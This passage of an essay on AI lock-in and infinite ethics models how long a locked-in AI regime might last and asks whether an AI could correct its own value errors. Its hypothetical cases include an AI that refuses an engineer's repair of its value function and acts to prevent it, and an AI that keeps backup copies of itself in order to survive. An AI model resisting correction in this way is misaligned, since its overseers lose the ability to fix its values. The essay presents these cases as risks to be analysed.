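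### A constant chance of ending

Even a very stable lock-in might end long before the universe does. A writer who uses the name MattAlexander made this argument on the forum LessWrong on 15 October 2025, in *Until the stars burn out?*, which models a lock-in as having the same small chance k of ending each year. Its chance of surviving n years is (1 − k)ⁿ, and adding up these chances gives its expected duration:

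Y = (1 − k) + (1 − k)² + (1 − k)³ + … = 1/k − 1

If k is one in a million, the lock-in lasts 999,999 years on average. That is a long time for the people living under it, but very short compared with the trillions of years that stars will keep shining.

A catastrophe could end the lock-in, or the AI could end it deliberately. If the AI maintained some state of the world only as a means to another goal, it would abandon that state if it found a better means. A more intelligent AI should be better at preventing catastrophes, but also quicker to notice that a policy no longer served its goal.

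MattAlexander guesses, with about 50% confidence, that k lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a trillion, which puts the average duration between about 100,000 years and a trillion years. The higher figure for k comes from computer and telephone systems designed to work 99.999% of the time, though MattAlexander concedes that a brief outage is quite different from a permanent collapse. The lower figure is based on a guess that AIs might be orders of magnitude better than humans at avoiding disasters. Neither is much of a basis for predicting what a galaxy-wide AI would do.

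A longer lock-in also spreads further, since an AI expanding at a steady speed fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. If it expands at a fraction s of the speed of light and k is small, the expected final volume works out at about

V = 8πs³/k³ cubic light years.

At a tenth of the speed of light and a k of one in a million, the expected volume is about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ cubic light years. That is six times the volume the AI would fill in exactly a million years, because the AI fills far more in the few cases where the lock-in lasts several million years. Halving k multiplies the expected volume by eight. The formula ignores the expansion of space, which would stop the AI's spread long before the lock-in ended if k were as low as one in a trillion.

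MattAlexander leaves one exception unresolved. If an AI could perform infinitely many computations in a finite time, even a short lock-in could contain infinite value or infinite suffering.

### A chance that falls, or that nobody knows

The formula 1/k − 1 holds only if k stays constant, but MattAlexander expects k to change. It might be high while the AI has rivals on Earth, fall as the AI spreads through space, and rise again if the AI meets other civilisations or runs short of resources. The post doesn't calculate the effect of a falling k, but a simple example shows that it can be large.

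Suppose the chance of ending in year n is 1/(n + 1)², so it is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second and 1/16 in the third. The chance of surviving N years is

(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²) … (1 − 1/(N + 1)²) = (N + 2) / (2(N + 1)).

The chance that the lock-in survives is 75% after one year, 67% after two and 50.5% after a hundred. It keeps falling towards 50% but never below it, so the lock-in has a 50% chance of lasting forever. If it survives its first century, the chance that it never ends is about 99%.

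An AI might be able to reduce some of its risks this quickly with few resources. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, imagine a set of copies, each of which has an independent chance µ of being destroyed in each period. The chance of losing all N copies at once is µᴺ, so each extra copy multiplies the risk by µ. They prove that the copies can have a chance of surviving forever even if their number grows only logarithmically with time.

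If µ is 1 in 1,000 per day, for example, an AI could keep one copy for the first 30 days, two until day 999, and three until about day 31,600, then add another each time its age grew about 32-fold. After a trillion years it would need only ten copies, and the chance that it would ever lose all its copies at once is about 3%.

Keeping copies of an AI protects it only against accidents that strike the copies independently. Sandberg and Armstrong expect risks that hit every copy at once to matter more in practice, and if such a risk never falls towards zero, the copies can't last forever. An argument that changed one AI's mind would be a shared risk, because identical copies would probably find it equally persuasive. A flaw in the system that replaces lost copies would be another.

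Political power could also become safer with time. Forethought describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secures its power for 10 years, uses those years to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Whether it rules forever depends on how fast the risk falls. To use invented numbers, if the chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves each period after that, the government has an 81% chance of ruling forever. If the chance stays at 10% per period, the government is certain to fall eventually, but its expected time in power is still infinite. This is because each period is 10% less likely to be completed than the one before but twice as long, so it adds 1.8 times as many years to the average.

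That government has only a 2.5% chance of lasting 344 billion years, so an infinite expected duration doesn't mean a lock-in will probably last a long time.

Uncertainty about k can have a similar effect even if k never changes. Suppose k lies in MattAlexander's range, with each tenfold interval equally likely. At the middle value, a lock-in lasts about 316 million years on average, but the average over the whole range is about 62 billion years. About 90% of that average comes from the one-in-seven chance that k is between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in a trillion.

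If k is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 in 100,000, the expected duration is infinite. Values of k near zero are improbable, but they allow correspondingly long lock-ins. Each tenfold step towards zero adds about 230,000 years to the average, and there are infinitely many such steps.

A one in a million chance that k is exactly zero would also make the expected duration infinite if the universe stayed habitable forever. If it stayed habitable for only 100 trillion years, the same chance would add 100 million years. We don't know whether the universe will last forever. *Cosmology at the End of Time* (2025) notes that a universe with constant dark energy has no end, but describes a nearly identical model in which time ends. An endless universe could also become too cold and empty to support any lock-in.

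An outside observer who didn't know k, the chance that the lock-in ends in any given year, would grow more confident in the lock-in as it survived. Suppose they initially thought k was equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. After 10 million years, they would be about 99.995% confident that it was one in a billion. Their estimate of the chance that the lock-in would end in the next year would have fallen from about 1 in 2 million to about 1 in 950 million, although the true k hadn't changed.

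In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney reaches a related conclusion about how long a deliberate improvement to the world might last. In one model, civilisation spreads through space and its potential value grows with the cube of time; in the other, it stays on Earth. Both models keep the yearly chance of losing the improvement constant, partly for simplicity and partly to avoid favouring the view that the far future matters most, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*. Allowing for uncertainty about such numbers makes the far future count for much more, but the result then depends on tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes.

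Anyone who rejects fanaticism should therefore be wary of judging a lock-in by its expected duration. A more informative measure is the probability that the lock-in outlasts a particular date, such as when most galaxies move out of reach.

### What early and late lock-in would cost

The AI described earlier fills the Milky Way with good lives and bans anyone from going further. A second AI uses all 20 billion reachable galaxies well but permanently ignores the possibility of reaching more. A third researches physics for a million years before sending out any spacecraft or making its plans permanent. The table shows what each AI loses if reachable resources are finite, and what it loses if fading dark energy would let it reach new galaxies forever.

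| Lock-in | What the AI loses if resources are finite | What it loses if resources are unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Early, permanent ban on leaving the Milky Way | All but one of 20 billion galaxies | All but one of an endless supply of galaxies |
| The same ban, but ending after a billion years | About 4 billion galaxies that have moved out of reach | A billion years of expansion, but no galaxy for good |
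| Early, permanent plan to use 20 billion galaxies and ignore the rest | Nothing | Every galaxy beyond the first 20 billion |
| Late plan, fixed after a million years of research | About 4 million galaxies | A million years of expansion if the research succeeds; if it fails, perhaps every galaxy beyond the first 20 billion |

The second AI would look faultless unless someone discovered that more was possible. It loses nothing by ignoring exotic possibilities in a finite universe, so its success with ordinary resources doesn't show what it would lose in an unlimited one.

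If resources are finite, how much the ban loses depends mainly on k. A k of 1 in 100,000 gives an average duration of about 100,000 years, during which about 0.002% of the reachable galaxies, or 400,000, would become unreachable. With a k of one in a trillion, the ban has an 86% chance of lasting more than 150 billion years, by which time only the Local Group would remain reachable. MattAlexander's range therefore includes both negligible and almost total losses.

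If resources are unlimited, a ban on expansion that eventually ends only delays it. An AI that started expanding a billion years late would always have reached fewer galaxies than one that started at once, but the gap would shrink towards zero as a share of all the galaxies reached. The loss is overwhelming only if the ban never ends, so the most important question is whether its yearly chance of ending falls fast enough that it could last forever.

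These comparisons assume that somebody uses the galaxies well once the ban ends. If the AI changes its mind, it can use them well itself. If a catastrophe destroys the AI and everyone else on Earth and beyond, the galaxies may stay empty, though Forethought estimates a roughly 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. A bad lock-in also loses less value if the alternative would soon have gone wrong anyway. Tarsney similarly argues that the value of attempts to improve the far future depends on how long the world would otherwise have stayed in the worse state.

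### Whether physics or curiosity would limit the loss

Under known physics, physical limits may eventually end every lock-in, including an AI's enforcement of a bad rule. Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant institution to run out of usable resources eventually, and Sandberg and Armstrong note that matter may become too unstable to store information.

Physical limits that would stop an AI from enforcing a bad rule forever are less reassuring than they sound, because they would also prevent most of the infinite value that the rule might lose. The most harmful lock-ins and the largest opportunities tend to depend on the same physics. For example, physics that let an AI keep reaching new galaxies forever might also let it permanently enforce a ban on reaching them. New universes are an exception, because an AI might have enough energy to create one only for a limited period. A lock-in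 that lasted through that period would lose the whole opportunity, even if it ended afterwards.

A locked-in goal could also give an AI a reason to keep investigating physics. An AI that wants as many good lives as possible can always use more resources, so discovering that it could have unlimited resources would be more useful than almost anything else. Even an AI that wanted something worthless would have this reason. Finnveden and colleagues think purely technological research is unlikely to change an institution's values, so an institution worried about its values drifting could still allow such research.

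The AI would have much less reason to continue researching new physics if its value function had a low maximum that the AI had almost reached, or if it gave new physics a probability of zero. If its goal was to preserve a particular state of the world, it might regard such research as a threat. An institution that allowed physics but banned philosophy could learn how to create universes but not which ones were worth creating.

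Exotic possibilities could even shorten a lock-in. MattAlexander imagines an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and can accept a 10% risk of destruction for a 0.1% chance of making 10,000 times as many. If it maximises the expected number, it takes the gamble, because the chance of making more adds ten times what it already expects to make, while the risk of destruction reduces that amount by only a tenth. After 50 such gambles, its chance of still existing would be about 0.5%. An AI with an unbounded value function might therefore be worse at preserving itself than one with more modest aims, and a long lock-in may be more likely under an AI that ignores exotic possibilities than one that pursues them.

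Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that institutions that kept doing philosophy might converge on similar behaviour from very different starting points, perhaps because there are moral truths to find or because cooperation with distant agents works. If so, a mistaken view about infinite value could last for trillions of years only in an institution that had stopped doing philosophy.

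## Whether an AI could correct its own mistake

An institution that kept doing philosophy might correct a mistaken view about infinite value, and many people would expect any very capable AI to work out infinite ethics by itself. Only a small number of human philosophers have studied the subject, and only for a few decades. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* quotes Bostrom's remark that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. Forethought expects that, with advanced AI, each person could run billions of separate processes of reflection, each simulating millions of years of thought.

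As the objection says, an AI would probably be able to correct its mistake. But it would also need a reason to do so, and whether it has one depends on what the mistake is about.

### Errors of fact and errors of value

An AI that wants as many good lives as possible might think a method of creating new universes has only a 1% chance of working, when it would work. Testing the method would use up one galaxy, and a working method would be worth 1,000 galaxies. The experiment has an expected gain of 0.01 × 1,000 − 1 = 9 galaxies, so the AI runs it and discovers its mistake. It doesn't have to care about the truth for its own sake, because a false belief about physics gets in the way of almost any goal.

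An error in the value function is different, because the AI would use the faulty function to judge any repair. The AI described earlier values x galaxies at 1 − e⁻ˣ because engineers added a ceiling to keep its sums finite, but the people it serves think each galaxy matters as much as the last. Suppose an engineer explains the mistake and offers to remove the ceiling. The AI understands the explanation and correctly predicts that, after the repair, it would give up five certain galaxies for a 99% chance of unlimited resources. But its current value function puts the five galaxies at 0.993 and the gamble at 0.99, so it refuses the repair as slightly harmful. Greater intelligence would only make it better at predicting the repair's effects and preventing the repair.

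An AI can protect a prior of zero in the same way. If it is certain that nobody can create a universe, it expects a more open-minded version of itself to waste galaxies on a search that must fail, so it sees correcting the prior as a mistake.

Rules for ranking infinite worlds have this problem too. Bostrom says a satisfactory repair to an aggregative view would have to end the paralysis, avoid fanaticism, avoid distorting ordinary decisions, and keep what made the view attractive. A person can apply these tests because they have convictions that don't come from the theory, such as that genocide is worse than no genocide. An AI whose value function was only a sum would have no separate convictions to test the sum against.

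Designers might avoid the trap by making the AI want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, which philosophers call wanting the good *de dicto*. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing to do. She has this motive if she would switch after learning that something else was better, but if she would carry on anyway, she cares about helping the poor. An AI that wanted to do what is best would treat its ceiling as a theory about what is best and would want to know if the theory was wrong, so it would have the same reason to correct its values as its beliefs about physics.

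The designers would still have to tell the AI what "best" means in terms it could investigate. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith is sceptical that there are objective moral truths. He sees ethics mainly as a way for agents to understand their choices more clearly and make them more coherent. If he is right, "best" might have to mean something like what certain people would want after long reflection, and the AI's corrections would depend on whose reflection it used and how.

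### Dai's case for philosophical competence

Wei Dai argues in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* that good values won't be enough. He wants AIs whose philosophical competence "scales with their other intellectual abilities", so that they can correct their users' philosophical errors instead of just deferring to them.

His reason is that nothing reveals the mistake when someone gets these questions wrong. An engineer who miscalculates the strength of a bridge finds out when it falls down, but a civilisation that wrongly decides it has no influence over richer universes can go on flourishing without noticing a loss. The people who might have existed in a new universe can't protest, either. Forethought makes a similar point about moral progress in general, arguing that many past wrongs ended partly because the victims organised and spoke up, which people who don't exist can't do.

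Deference then becomes dangerous. A government that has never thought about infinite value might ask its AI to settle every reachable galaxy under a permanent plan. If the AI shares the government's values and does as it is told, it will carry out the plan, including its mistake. The kind of AI Dai wants would first explain what value the plan might lose.

In a recent interview with Forethought, Dai and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether we need to solve metaphilosophy before we can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it can succeed. They also discussed whether the wisdom of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science, and whether a good future requires people to agree about philosophy or only to design good institutions.

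A lag matters because it leaves a period in which an AI can do things that it can't yet evaluate. If an AI learned to create universes after 50 years of research but needed 1,000 years to work out which ones were worth creating, it would be able to create them for 950 years before it could judge them. An AI that took 1,000 years to learn both would be less capable but much safer.

The interview also covered "illegible problems", meaning crucial issues that hardly anyone has noticed. Infinite value is plausibly one of them. Developers fix an AI that writes bad code because customers complain, but no customer will complain that an AI ranks infinite populations badly.

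Dai argues more convincingly that an AI could make a mistake than that the mistake would lose much value. If nobody can influence richer universes or create new ones, an AI that never settled these questions might lose little or nothing. But an AI would have to do some of the philosophy Dai has in mind to find out whether it could safely leave them unsettled.

### The case that good AI and time are enough

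In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that an AI could correctly settle the main questions of morality. Even if no AI could, he thinks AIs would probably get closer to the truth than humans do.

He points out that philosophy needs no laboratory, so AIs could make progress on it quickly. Humans also seem to know many things they can't verify, such as that stars go on existing after they have moved out of sight forever. Evolution selected for reproduction rather than for getting such questions right, but humans still gained a general ability to reason. An AI might likewise become good at philosophy as a by-product of becoming good at everything else, especially if its developers were also aiming for that.

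He adds that current AI models have picked up many human intuitions from human writing, and so agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. This partly answers the worry about an AI whose value function is only a sum. A system trained on human writing would probably have a mixture of convictions and could use some of them to criticise others.

#### A ladder of judges

One of his proposals relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions. The best AIs would then grade a more capable generation, and so on.

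Errors could accumulate across generations. If each generation had a 95% chance of choosing successors that were better philosophers, and not just more persuasive ones, the chance that ten in a row would choose well is about 60%. Later generations might repair some earlier errors, but a generation selected for persuasiveness would be a poor judge of which errors needed repair.

#### Testing reasoning where answers are known

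Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, has another proposal, in which developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions and another to simplicity. The developers would then test the AIs on mathematics, science and forecasting, and ask the best performers questions whose answers nobody can check.

The contest could catch some of these errors. An AI that gave zero probability to every surprising theory of physics would do badly once one of them proved true. But the contest can't distinguish between AIs that differ only about infinite cases. An AI that ranks worlds by comparing their value within expanding regions and one that uses hyperreal totals could give the same answer to every finite question, get identical scores, and then disagree about which universe to create.

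Bentham's Bulldog suggests using several methods and trusting the answers they converge on. Convergence would be good evidence if the AIs had reached their answers independently. But if they had all learned from the same few dozen papers, most of them might give up neutrality only because most of the philosophers did.

He also concedes that careful reflection may only make an AI's beliefs consistent with one another, so that an AI with the wrong starting points stays wrong. This is a particular risk in infinite ethics because Pareto and neutrality contradict each other, and an AI can restore consistency by giving up either one.

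### Reasoning that can be checked and reasoning that can't

AI systems have recently become very good at problems with checkable answers. In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, with a proof that a computer has checked step by step.

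AI has shown the same ability in physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from experts in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of about $2.30 each. Without internet access, it still solved 46, but it wrongly dismissed two of the other four as impossible.

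The researchers first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. The experts could correct their mistake because both they and the AI could go back over the calculation. No comparable procedure exists for an AI and a philosopher who disagree about whether moving happy planets closer together makes a universe better.

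Chandra and colleagues stress that their problems come from a late stage of research, after someone has chosen a good question and turned it into a calculation. In their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting question when the first proves too hard. The researchers didn't measure this and accept that others' experiences may differ.

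Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure judgement of this kind in *TASTE*. They asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and used the preferences of experienced researchers as the answer key. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the key on 60% of 92 pairs, or about 55. The estimate for human researchers was 77%. Guessing would get 46 pairs right on average and, if the pairs were independent, would score at least as high as Fable 5 about 4% of the time.

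Almost every other model also scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at practical tasks. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points, so we can't tell from these results which model has the best judgement.

The low scores may partly reflect how the test works. When the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 got 69% right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models paid too much attention to how well each one fitted the question. The researchers think future models could close the gap.

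The level of agreement among the human researchers in the test is just as relevant to infinite ethics. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only confident judgements, and to 77% when only pairs with a clear difference in score were kept. So the answer key covers the cases that experts find easiest to agree on. An answer key for the hardest questions about infinite worlds would be difficult to assemble at all.

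Two other studies offer similar evidence. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI models with work that scientists later published. In blind review by experts, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected chance of success. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had agents propose and rank 415 small experiments. The agents' favourites were more likely than random picks to be the experiments that AI judges valued most, but Kanke couldn't show that following the rankings was better than running the first experiment the agent wrote down.

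None of these studies is about ethics, and research taste is only loosely related to philosophical skill. Anthropic has built three more relevant benchmarks for "conceptual reasoning", which covers questions whose answers cannot practically be verified and have to be judged by argument. One uses expert-rated arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI risk. A model can do well on it by judging arguments as the experts do, so the benchmark would not reveal an error they share.

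There appears to be no published test of how language models handle infinite stakes or tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Such a test would take few resources. Researchers could offer a model the same gamble with ordinary, enormous and infinite prizes, vary the wording, and check whether its choices stayed consistent. This would show whether the model had a stable view, even if nobody could say whether that view was right.

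Training models to do better on these benchmarks might not solve the wider problem. In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators wrote that it was unclear how far improvement on one hard-to-verify benchmark would carry over to others, and suspected that models would already be much stronger if such transfer were easy. Current evidence gives more reason to expect AIs to correct their mistakes about physics than those about value.

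### Leaving the question open

An AI that can't yet trust its judgement about infinite value could postpone the decision, much as Carlsmith advises people today to leave it to wiser successors. In *On infinite ethics*, he says finding the answer will take more than a few papers. He expects a full understanding to draw on all the relevant mathematics, physics and philosophy, perhaps in terms that no one alive could grasp.

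Bostrom's suggestion that ordinary decency may be the most likely way to achieve infinite good supports much the same conduct. But it depends on an estimate of what makes infinite good more likely, and if that estimate changed slightly, the same reasoning could support doing something terrible. Carlsmith's advice rests on a judgement about competence: he distrusts drastic plans from people, himself included, who have thought about infinity for a few hours or even a few years. A new estimate therefore wouldn't be enough to make him abandon ordinary work.

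Carlsmith considers another way infinite stakes might leave ordinary priorities unchanged. If the universe contains infinitely many agents who choose as we do, then improving our surroundings is evidence that infinitely many other places are better too. Expansionism would count that as an improvement, so perhaps each agent should look after its own region. He doubts it would stay that simple, because an agent's choices may also be linked to those of very different beings, and he expects dealings with them to become strange.

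An AI in control of a galaxy could leave the question open while keeping people safe, using some resources for good lives now, studying physics and philosophy, and avoiding any step that it couldn't undo. It would also have to keep its own values open to correction, since reflecting for a million years would achieve little if it had already decided to reject the result.

### What waiting costs

On Ord's figures, about three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies move out of reach each year, or roughly one in seven billion. An AI could therefore gain more from a small improvement in its decision than it would lose by waiting.

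To illustrate the gain with invented numbers, suppose the right plan would achieve everything possible with the galaxies still in reach and a wrong plan would achieve 10% of that. If the AI has a 50% chance of choosing correctly now, it can expect to achieve 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%. The table shows how much more reliable its choice would have to become for a period of reflection to break even.

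| Time spent reflecting | Reachable galaxies lost | Chance of choosing correctly needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | About 3,000 | 50.00001% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 50.01% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 65% |
| 10 billion years | 80% | Impossible, even with certainty |

A million years of thought would be worth the delay if it improved the AI's chance of being right by about one part in 8,000. Ten billion years would be too long no matter what the AI learned, unless new physics allowed it to reach more galaxies.

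The loss of galaxies is probably a smaller problem than the risk of something going wrong during the wait. If waiting added even a one in a million chance per year of a catastrophe that destroyed everything, the expected loss each year would be about 6,700 times the loss of the three galaxies. Over a million years, the catastrophe would have a 63% chance of happening. So an AI should worry less about the expansion of space than about whether it and the people around it can stay safe and open-minded for that long.

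### How reflection could go wrong

Further moral reflection can lead people to disagree more. Forethought compares people reflecting on morality to two people who start at the same spot and walk in slightly different directions. They are still close after 10 metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. People today agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both are useful for almost any goal. Once technology makes both plentiful, those who care only about pleasure and those who care about satisfying preferences may want very different futures.

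The same could happen with infinite value. Nearly everyone agrees that an infinite heaven is better than an infinite hell, but this gives little help in comparing two infinite worlds that each contain good and bad lives. An AI that began by studying the Pareto principle might end up with a different rule from one that began with neutrality. The AI could run thousands of reflections from different starting points and treat disagreement among them as a warning. If they never agreed, it would know that its decision depended on its starting point, but it would still have to decide.

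Even agreement can result from pressure or rewards rather than good reasons. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that its members should give up polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. AIs whose trainers reward them for reassuring answers might also come to agree without any of them having found a good reason.

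Reflection can still be very valuable. MacAskill used to think that, if humanity survives, the future would achieve less than 1% of its potential value on average. Some of the arguments in the essay moved him towards 10%, and closer analysis brought him back to between 5% and 10%. A change of that size after a few years of work suggests that we should have little confidence in early estimates, and that an AI should be slow to make any of them permanent.

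The people in charge of an AI may not want open-ended reflection. Forethought points out that politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, MacAskill suggested training AIs to help users reflect on their own values without pushing them towards one moral view. That would help users who wanted to reflect, but users could still choose not to.

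#### No neutral way to wait

An AI that postpones its decision about infinite value still has to make choices that affect the outcome, including which experiments to allow, how much risk to accept, and when to stop reflecting. Carlsmith describes being passive about infinite outcomes as letting something other than our own agency determine them.

His own views make it hard to see waiting as a way to avoid having infinite influence. He thinks an infinite universe is at least plausible, and his best guess is that the right decision theory counts acausal influence. So he gives a substantial probability to all of his actions already having infinite influence. If an AI shared these views, its decision to wait would be evidence that infinitely many similar AIs were waiting too, which could be good or bad.

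Waiting also closes some options while keeping others open. If an AI could create new universes only while it had a rare and short-lived source of energy, waiting a thousand years might mean never creating any. It would have to judge whether missing the opportunity was worse than creating a universe full of suffering, which is the sort of question it had hoped to postpone by waiting.

#### Clever arguments

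An AI that stays open to new ideas about infinite value will meet many arguments for drastic action. Suppose it examines a million of them and only one is sound. If the AI misses the flaw in 1 of every 10,000 unsound arguments, about 100 of them will convince it. An argument that convinces the AI then has only about a 1% chance of being sound. People or other AIs might also design some of the arguments to persuade it, which would make the odds worse.

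AI developers have already had to decide how a model should respond to such arguments. In the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to stay firm against seemingly compelling arguments for crossing one of a few absolute limits, including ones it comes up with itself. Claude can find an argument interesting and still decline to act on it. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, keeps their judgement within firm boundaries set by the company and subject to human oversight.

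The drawback of firmness is that the AI would reject the one sound argument along with the hundred unsound ones. It could reduce this problem by requiring stronger arguments for actions that are harder to undo. A modest argument might justify an experiment whose results the AI could ignore if they turned out to be misleading. Creating a universe that it could never influence again should require a much stronger argument.
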